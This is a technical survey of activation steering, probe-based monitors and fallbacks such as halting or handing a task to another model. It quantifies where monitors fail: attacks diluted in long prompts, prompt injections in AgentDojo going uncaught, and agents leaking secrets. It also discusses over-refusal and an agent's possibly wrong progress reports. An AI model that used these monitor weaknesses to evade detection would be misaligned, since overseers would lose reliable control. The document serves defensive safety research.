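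Many of these results come from small or older models and from behaviours that are harder to steer than refusal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, always-on refusal vectors made five of seven models refuse at least 93% of harmful prompts. But a fixed message would be enough for a refusal. As a fallback, steering would be most useful for getting the model to continue safely, and the evidence for that use is the weakest.

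### Side effects on other behaviour

A steered fallback that continues the task must also keep the rest of its behaviour acceptable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using a vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal. On three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

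For each working vector, the researchers generated replies at five strengths and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, and the largest exceeded one point on the smallest model. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

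Many of the side effects followed the same pattern, with replies becoming more elaborate or more terse. Others were harder to guess. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors can't predict such a pair of effects, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

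Some steering directions with no obvious connection to safety also weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found this in three models and largely repaired it by removing one learned component from the steering vectors. This brought the average success rate of attacks below its unsteered level on two models and close to it on the third, while preserving most of the intended effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering can also increase refusals of harmless prompts.

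Researchers disagree about whether a developer can spot dangerous steering vectors by their similarity to the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which this similarity predicted the loss of safety, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and a vector's measured effect on refusal. Until this is settled, a developer has to test each vector's effect on safety directly.

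Ong and colleagues also developed a way to forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered replies. They fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer, and a probe r that recognizes each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

If Wv is (0.5, −2) and r is (1, 1), their dot product is −1.5, so the method predicts that steering will suppress that behaviour. For the 10% of side effects that it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These predictions could help a developer choose what to test, but they are far from a verified fallback.

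A gate limits these side effects to flagged requests, but may not remove them there. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B against one kind of hallucination caused large swings in its political views and implicit bias, and that conditional steering did not solve the problem. A change in thoroughness or initiative hardly matters for a short refusal, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that is still running commands.

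### What a hard stop costs

Advocates of steering reply that stopping also has consequences. If 1% of requests were harmful, the gate on Hermes 2 Pro would flag about 81 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones in every 10,000, so roughly two-thirds of the requests it stopped would be harmless. A strong refusal vector would also refuse most of these, but steering that still produced an answer could help with the safe part of a request. A fixed refusal can also do harm, for example when a suicidal user needs a response that recognizes their distress.

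Handing over to another model avoids some of this waste. In its launch post, quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than an outright refusal, and says that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover. Anthropic's support pages also describe a setting that pauses the conversation instead, so the user can edit the message and try again or send it to the less capable model.

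Handing over to people is more expensive, so a system needs to do it sparingly. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant at Airbnb that handles millions of conversations a month. Previously, one model both decided whether to involve a person and wrote the reply. Now a model has to call a separate escalation tool, so the decision is explicit and logged. In a live test, hard escalations fell from 5.6% to 3.1% of responses and softer ones from 9.6% to 2.5%, while the number of cases that reached staff stayed roughly steady. The system also has a conservative fallback for errors, which cannot introduce new actions or bypass the safety checks.

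### ALTSTEER and constructive refusals

*ALTSTEER*, from August 2026, aims to make steering more useful than a hard stop. When its gate opens, the model should refuse and then offer an explanation or a safe alternative. For example, after declining to write a program that exploits a security flaw, it might offer to explain how to report flaws responsibly.

At each layer, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the refusal vector and the activation at the end of the prompt. It opens if the average across layers is above zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that opened it were harmful. Using only the last layer caught 88.8% of harmful prompts, but a smaller share of the prompts that opened the gate were harmful.

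ALTSTEER then adds two vectors, the first of which promotes refusal. The second comes from subtracting activations for bare refusals from activations for explained refusals to the same prompts. It may still partly promote refusal, so the method removes any component that lies along the first vector. For example, if the first vector is (2, 0) and the second is (1, 3), this leaves (0, 3).

The strengths change as the reply gets longer. At token i of a reply of at most T tokens, they are

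refusal strength = r₀ × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = a₀ × (1 + √(i/T))

The researchers used r₀ = 1.5, a₀ = 1 and T = 512 on Llama. The refusal strength starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 at token 128 and would end at 0, while the other strength starts at 1, rises to 1.5 at token 128 and would end at 2. The early push towards refusal is meant to establish a boundary before the model starts to offer help.

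The table shows results for Llama on 1,345 harmful prompts. The last column is the share of all replies that offered an alternative without leaking harmful information.

| Method | Offered an alternative | Share of those that leaked harmful information | Safe alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 30.7% | 2.0% | 30.1% |
| AdaSteer | 39.4% | 10.7% | 35.1% |
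| Refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of safe alternatives and hardly changed Llama's scores on mathematics or harmless requests that sound alarming. But it also made leaks more common. Replies with a leaking alternative rose from about 2% of all replies to 13% (the first two columns multiplied together). This count leaves out harmful replies that offered no alternative, so the total increase in harm may be smaller. On Qwen 2.5 7B, which already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, ALTSTEER lowered the figure to 83.1%.

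ALTSTEER also does little to stop a model that would otherwise comply. Its gate measures how far the model already leans towards refusal, so it may stay closed when the model is about to answer a harmful request. With steering, Llama's refusal rate stayed the same or fell by about one percentage point on each of the four sets of harmful prompts. Mistral 7B, which is less protected, refused 42% of the prompts in one set without steering and 51% with it. ALTSTEER is therefore better seen as a way to improve refusals than as a backup for a model that fails to refuse.

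Rewriting bare refusals can also make them constructive, without steering. The researchers tested a system that detected bare refusals and asked the same model to rewrite them with a safe suggestion. On Llama, it matched ALTSTEER on one set of prompts and beat it on the other three, including JailbreakBench, where it scored 87% against 81%. It needed an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt instead of one. That is a lot of extra computation if every prompt is harmful, but if only 1% were, it would add less than 1% to the total number of calls, not counting false alarms. The comparison doesn't include how often the rewritten replies leaked harmful information.

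### An agent halfway through a database migration

The choice is harder when the model is an agent partway through a task. Suppose an online shop takes 50 orders a minute, and an agent is moving its records to a new database. The agent copies the old records, closes the old database to new orders, copies the last few records, and opens the new one. After some checks, it deletes the old database. A monitor reads the agent's activations and can fire at any point.

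| State when the monitor fires | Effect of halting | Safest fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, with the old database still in use | the shop keeps running | halt |
| Old database closed, new one not yet open | the shop can't take orders | run a tested script that reopens the old database |
| New database in use for ten minutes | the shop keeps running | halt and call a person, because going back could lose 500 orders |
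| Next command would delete the old database | the shop keeps running and the old records survive | block the command and call a person |

In the second state, a halt would cost 1,500 orders if a person took 30 minutes to respond. A script that reopens the old database in one minute would cost 50. Suppose a steered agent would do the same 95% of the time, but would make a mistake that closed the shop for two hours the other 5%. Its expected cost would be

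0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 6,000 ≈ 350 orders

On these assumptions, steering is better than halting but worse than the script. If nobody had written a script, steering might be the best option. In the first state, running the same steered agent would be a needless risk, because halting would only cause a delay.

OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and blocking them when no reviewer is available. That rule is right before the agent closes the old database to orders, and again before it deletes that database. But once the old database is closed, blocking every further change would keep the shop offline, so approval has to come before the task reaches a point where it can't safely stop.

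Another model could take over, and there is some evidence that this can work mid-task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5's safeguards handed 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the same underlying model without these safeguards and 82.7% for Opus alone. But these scores measure task success, not disruption along the way, such as a shop being unable to take orders for an hour during a migration that eventually succeeds.

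If the alarm went off because a hidden instruction in a customer record misled the agent, that instruction is still in the conversation when steering begins. A replacement model that receives the whole conversation will process it too. The script won't, and a person or new model could start from a report on the database produced by ordinary software instead of the conversation.

A developer can also combine these fallbacks by restricting what the agent can do after an alarm. The developer might allow it only to inspect the databases, run the recovery script or call a person. Steering could then help the agent choose among these actions, but if steering failed, the agent still couldn't delete anything. The developer would have to prepare a safe set of actions for each stage of the migration before it starts, and have ordinary software track the stage, since the agent's account of its progress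 may be wrong.

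## How accurate monitors are at usable alarm rates

An alarm triggers conditional steering, refusals and handovers, and a self-limiting correction applies a similar test each time it compares an activation with its threshold. When the risk is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor seems accurate.

### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are risky. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces

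correct alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or 8.3%, are right. In general, with base rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Reducing false alarms would make a larger share of a monitor's alarms correct, and it would help far more than improving detection. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, even a monitor that caught all 1,000 risky requests would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. The table shows the effect of reducing false alarms at a detection rate of 90%.

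| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor also detects less. The most useful measure is therefore how much it detects at a false-alarm rate the service can tolerate. That rate depends on what the system does after an alarm, since weak steering on a few tokens harms an innocent user less than a refusal does.

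### What AUROC leaves out

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. The probes read activations from Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o. The best one had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data and used about a millionth of the computation needed to run a separate language model.

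At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the test data, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. They saw the probe as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of perhaps 20% to 40%, followed by a check that uses more compute.

A high AUROC can hide this weakness because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Suppose 60% of risky cases score above all benign ones, and the other 40% score above nine-tenths of benign cases but below the remaining tenth. The AUROC is

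0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96

Yet at any false-alarm rate below 10%, the monitor detects only 60% of risky cases.

On the same high-stakes task, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a monitor that combined a probe with a simple text classifier. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it detected only 64% of cases at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms and 74% at one certified for 10%. On another task, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, a combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72% and 78% of cases at the corresponding thresholds.

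### Certifying a false-alarm limit

To certify a threshold, a developer needs evidence that it will keep false alarms within the limit on new cases. Developers usually run the monitor on a sample of benign cases and set the threshold near the top of their scores. But a small sample may contain no high-scoring cases, in which case the threshold will be too low.

Suppose the developer uses the highest score in the sample as the threshold. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all benign cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample scores below t. Each case has a 95% chance of doing so, and if the m cases are independent, the chance that they all do is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

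0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

With 58 cases the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%, so the developer needs at least 59. For any limit f, the smallest sample is

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

| Limit on false alarms | Benign cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the smallest samples that allow a certified threshold, and they produce a very cautious one. With more cases, the developer can lower the threshold and detect more. For a 5% limit, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 cases, or at the twelfth-highest with 372.

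This caution explains part of the 64% detection rate. The high-stakes task had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. Only 0.7% of new benign cases exceeded it, far below the 5% limit. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and a higher detection rate.

But a larger sample can't separate overlapping scores. The refusal task had 372 benign cases, yet a probe used without the text classifier detected only 72% at the certified 5% threshold. Even without the safety margin, it would have detected only 75%.

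The benign cases also have to be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will face. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent's tools may return malicious instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the paper counts all ten attempts as one case because they are not independent.

Thresholds calibrated on 100 benign cases and certified for 10% false alarms produced false alarms on 19% to 20% of the test cases. A rate this high would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The certificate was correct for the calibration tasks, but the test cases came from different tasks.

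At the 5% limit, no monitor caught more than 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction. One version caught none of them, despite an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts.

For a fourth task, in which agents used a web browser, the study had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never fired. A false-alarm rate means little without the detection rate, because both are zero for a monitor that never fires.

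### How false alarms add up

If errors are independent across tokens, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of 500-token replies. To reduce that share to 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 50,000 tokens. For an agent that processes 200,000 tokens, it would have to be about one in 20 million.

If false alarms on different tokens aren't independent, the per-token rate doesn't determine the share of replies that contain one. That share could be as low as 0.1% if all the false alarms fell in the same few replies, or as high as 50% if no reply contained more than one. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole replies or whole runs.

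Raghav (2026) made such a measurement in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. An agent had access to a secret, such as a software deployment token, and its operator had instructed it never to share the secret. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether that output would leak the secret.

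Raghav set the probe's threshold so that 5% of outputs in ordinary episodes, where nobody asked for the secret, would trigger an alarm. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%). A commercial language model that read the conversation caught 26% at a similar alarm rate. But only 24% of the probe's alarms were for real leaks, because about 2% of the outputs it checked contained one.

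In episodes where the agent never leaked the secret, the probe typically made 23 checks. With independent errors at the 5% rate, the share of these episodes with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 69%

The monitor raised at least one false alarm in 59% of the episodes in which the agent did nothing wrong, so a system that stopped the agent at the first alarm would have halted most of them. The share would have been higher if false alarms had not tended to cluster in the same episodes.

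A threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes. A stricter threshold flagged about 5% of them but caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. Even this result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed leaks.

The right threshold therefore depends on what an alarm triggers. If it triggers steering or review of a single output, the lenient threshold might be acceptable. If it halts the agent or keeps steering on for the rest of the run, the developer needs the strict threshold, even though it misses most leaks.

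The probe also gave little advance warning. Its AUROC was 0.98 for predicting whether the current output would leak the secret. In the development episodes, its AUROC was 0.75 for predicting whether the next output would leak it, and 0.53, barely better than chance, for predicting whether the agent would ever leak it. This leaves time to steer the output that is about to leak the secret, but not to alert a person several rounds earlier.

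The probe fired at least 97% of the time when the agent had just read the secret and was about to share it, whether or not the operator allowed sharing, so it wasn't specific to forbidden disclosures. Reading activations added little in this experiment, since a simple word-count classifier trained on the same examples had an AUROC of 0.96.

### Google's probes and the effect of longer inputs

A probe can also fail when its input is much longer than the text it was trained on. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts padded with large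 amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table gives error rates for four probes that differ in how they combine token scores, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate monitor.

| Error | Average of all tokens | Attention-weighted average | Highest-scoring tokens | Highest-scoring window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
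| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a 10,000-token prompt, it is (20 × 5 − 9,980)/10,000 ≈ −0.99, so the probe misses the request.

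Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. In a prompt of almost a million tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score high by chance, so the probe fired on 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd token, and the windows are small enough for a short harmful passage to fill one. The probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones.

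The monitor did worse in other new contexts. It missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, and it raised false alarms on 7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions and 11% of longer, harmless cybersecurity conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of the short questions and 20% of the longer conversations. No method was best on every test, so a developer can't assume that a monitor that handles one change of context will handle another.

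The researchers set their thresholds with the base rate of attacks in mind. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity as less serious than either. These weights suit a service where almost all requests are harmless, but a developer worried about even one catastrophic answer would choose different ones.

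### A monitor for long cybersecurity sessions

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) presents a monitor that addresses several of these problems. It reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, but has only about 350,000 parameters itself. The monitor is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the session at every token, so each score can take account of earlier messages.

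The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations, with a median length of about 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. They came from real use, outside vendors and an automated system that tried to get models to help with attacks. A language model split the conversations into about a million chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless.

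Alfano and colleagues found that monitors were better at locating harm within a conversation when trained on a label for each chunk rather than one label for the whole conversation. They measured AUROC only over false-alarm rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In one matched comparison, the monitor trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. The monitor trained on conversation labels was slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any harm. A steering gate needs a monitor that can locate the harm if it is to switch off once the harm has passed.

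Because false alarms accumulate, the researchers set thresholds by whole session, counting a session as flagged if any chunk in it triggered an alarm. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of benign sessions in the validation data. At the 5% setting, the monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. At the 1% setting, the figures were 65.0% and 27.7%.

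The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same labelling process, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests from another benchmark, at the 1% setting, Kimi K3 detected 57.6% of harmful requests and raised 1 false alarm on 750 harmless ones, while the probe detected 67.6% and raised 15 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on the type of traffic. At the 5% setting, the monitor flagged 5.4% of all benign sessions in the test set. It flagged 2.5% of those from the automated system, 6.9% of those from real use and 19% of those from one vendor, though the vendor figure has wide uncertainty. In a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

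These differences matter a lot if harmful sessions are rare. The next table applies the measured rates to a service where one session in a thousand is harmful, with the detection rate assumed to be the same for both kinds of benign traffic.

| Setting | Harmful sessions detected | Share of alarms that are right, test-set traffic | Share of alarms that are right, coding traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
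| 5% | 94.1% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 7.6% | 47% |

At the stricter setting, almost half the alarms on easy traffic would be correct, a far higher share than in the opening example. On more difficult traffic, fewer than one in ten would be correct even at this setting.

The monitor's alarm can also come too late to stop the first harmful step, though it may still prevent further harm. The first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of 2,828 harmful sessions and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alarm. In sessions that mixed harmful and harmless material, the monitor also flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign sessions. Some of those flagged chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them, so labeling errors may explain part of this difference.

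The monitor is fast enough to control steering while the model writes. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor. The system withheld each token until the monitor had scored it. In the shared arrangement, this raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

More training data improved the monitor, with no clear plateau, but the data had to resemble real use. A monitor trained only on sessions from the automated system scored 0.70 on sessions from real users and vendors, on the same restricted AUROC scale. Training on a similar amount of data from all the sources raised the score to 0.84. A developer who trains a monitor only on synthetic attacks may therefore overestimate its accuracy in real use.

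### Rules that combine several signals

Instead of one score for harm, a monitor can look for several concepts and fire only when they occur together. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a small network to recognize 23 concepts in a model's activations, such as making a threat, taxation and payment tools. One of their rules detects scams that impersonate a tax authority:

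fire if (making a threat) and (taxation)

Requiring a monitor to detect two concepts before it acts reduces false alarms. If each concept were detected by mistake in 5% of harmless conversations, and the errors were independent, both would be detected in 0.25%. The OR rules in CAST increase false alarms because either condition alone can trigger steering.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse. For each, they wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group to test a rule against racist content. GAVEL's false-alarm rates on these conversations were between 0% and 2%, and its average accuracy implies it detected about 92% of misuse. It added less than 1% to the time per token.

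On general conversations from the UltraChat dataset, however, the false-alarm rate was 8.8%. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 1% of alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate may be partly due to some rules being broad. The phishing rule can fire when a conversation involves both creating content and personal information, as a request for help with a CV might. Most of the experiments also counted a concept as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, so longer conversations had more chances to satisfy a rule by accident.

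In the same experiments, CAST's gate had an average false-alarm rate of 60%, whereas Lee and colleagues' results on several models imply a rate of 2% to 3%. Part of the problem was how the gate was set. For shopping scams, CAST had an AUROC of 0.94 but a false-alarm rate of 96%, so its scores separated harmful from harmless conversations well but its threshold was wrong. For tax scams, its AUROC was 0.08, which means that harmless conversations nearly always scored higher than harmful ones. Reversing the direction of the comparison would have raised the AUROC to 0.92.

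### Sending uncertain cases to a larger classifier

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on all traffic and one that needs more on a small part of it. In the opening example, the first monitor would send the 10,890 requests it flagged to the second. Suppose the second is a larger model that confirms 95% of the risky requests among them and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. This leaves 855 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so 81% of the remaining alarms are correct, and the larger model processes only 1.1% of the traffic.

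The improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the larger model confirmed half of the false alarms, only 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Raghav tested combinations that raised an alarm only when the probe and a second check of the same text agreed. At the strict setting, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. A second check would be more useful if it had information the probe lacked, such as a draft of the agent's reply.

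A cascade that checks only alarms also can't recover anything the first monitor missed. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by giving the probe two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, accept the probe's judgement that the request is harmless
- above the upper threshold, accept its judgement that the request is an attack
- between them, ask a larger language model

When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. Another setting also did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

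McKenzie and colleagues tested an earlier version that sent the cases with probe scores nearest the middle to a language model and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this did better than either monitor alone. The combination helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, and that it worked well as the first stage of a cascade. By January 2026, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that begin with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's internal traffic,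 which runs from probes to a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

In conditional steering, waiting for the larger second-stage classifier delays the reply, but proceeding without it may let part of a harmful reply through. A developer could turn steering on at the probe's alarm and let the larger classifier decide whether to keep it on. Most false alarms would then affect only a short stretch of text. Alfano and colleagues suggest using their monitor to trigger steering, but they tested only its detection, so how well the two work together remains unknown.

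## How much capability a switch saves

A false alarm turns steering on for a harmless request, so it does only as much damage as steering does to the answer. If steering never made such answers worse, a developer could leave it on all the time and not worry about harmful requests that a monitor would miss. The value of a switch therefore depends on how much always-on steering degrades answers to harmless requests and how much of that damage the switch prevents.

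### The trade between lost capability and missed harm

Let c be the share of harmless requests that fail because of steering, through either a wrong answer or a needless refusal. A switch with a false-alarm rate of f steers only that fraction of harmless requests, so it cuts the average cost from c to

f × c

If f is 1%, the switch avoids 99% of the damage. But it also leaves unsteered every risky request that the monitor misses.

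In this illustrative example, a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are risky. Its monitor flags 90% of risky requests and 1% of harmless ones. Steering makes 5% of harmless requests fail and lowers the share of risky requests that get a harmful reply from 60% to 10%.

| | Harmless requests that fail because of steering | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 600 |
| Always-on steering | 49,950 | 100 |
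| Switch | about 500 | 150 |

Compared with always-on steering, the switch avoids about 49,450 failures on harmless requests but allows 50 more harmful replies, so it is the better choice if one harmful reply is less bad than about 989 failures. Compared with no steering, it prevents 450 harmful replies but causes 500 failures, so it is the better choice if one harmful reply is worse than about 1.1 failures. Few developers would consider a harmful reply less bad than 1.1 failures, but many would consider help with a biological weapon worse than 989.

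In general, let p be the base rate, d the detection rate, and u and s the shares of risky requests that get a harmful reply without and with steering. The switch and always-on steering are equally good when one harmful reply is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)c / (p(1 − d)(u − s))

failures. This is the earlier condition for conditional steering, with the loss from a missed request now divided into the chance that steering would have prevented a harmful reply and the damage such a reply does. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter. A higher break-even point favours the switch.

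| Change to the example | Break-even point (failures per harmful reply) |
|---|---|
| None | 989 |
| Steering costs 0.5 points instead of 5 | 99 |
| The monitor detects 99% of risky requests instead of 90% | 9,890 |
| One request in 100 is risky instead of one in 1,000 | 98 |
| The false-alarm rate is 30% instead of 1% | 699 |

The false-alarm rate matters little here, because a switch that fires on 30% of harmless requests still leaves the other 70% unsteered. It matters more in the comparison with no steering, where raising the rate to 30% increases the lower limit from 1.1 failures to 33.

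For a graded gate such as DSAS, the gate's average output on harmless requests replaces f, provided damage is proportional to steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested a version that weakens all steering as the probe's measured accuracy falls, reaching zero when the probe does no better than chance. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this version achieved about the same trade-off as ordinary DSAS with one fewer setting to tune.

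The formula also assumes that every harmless request has the same f and c. Both are probably higher for harmless requests that look like harmful ones, and an average over ordinary traffic can hide this.

### PatchBench and the damage near harmful requests

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on ordinary exam questions and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks and removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts without a clear harmful aim. They gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, found 6,380 replies that were unsafe and answered the request. A language model then ranked each model's replies by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept the 50 clearest failures. This left 400 verified failures,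 most about weapons or cyberattacks.

Each failure has a set of 30 prompts. The set contains the original prompt, 19 harmful variants such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts copy the structure of the original, and five reuse its alarming words. For example, if the original asked how to silence a pistol with household materials, one harmless prompt might ask how to quieten a washing machine with them, and another might ask when police forces first used silencers.

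The main experiment tested four methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAST and always-on steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength, so the main difference between them is the gate. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of similar but harmless prompts answered.

| Model | No steering | Always-on steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
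|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

The unsteered models refused some of the harmful prompts because a change in wording sometimes triggered their safety training. The next table shows how many points each method lowered the model's MMLU score.

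| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 66.5 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Loss with always-on steering | 20.8 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 17.2 |
| Loss with CAST | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Loss with AdaSteer | 2.5 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Loss with AlphaSteer | 4.9 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 10.2 |

The switch saved 6 to 20 points on exam questions, but it refused 7 to 29 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than always-on steering did. At a base rate of one in 1,000, and if every unrefused harmful prompt counts as a harmful reply, the break-even point calculated from these scores ranges from about 580 failures on Gemma to 1,320 on Qwen. The illustrative figure of 989 is within this range.

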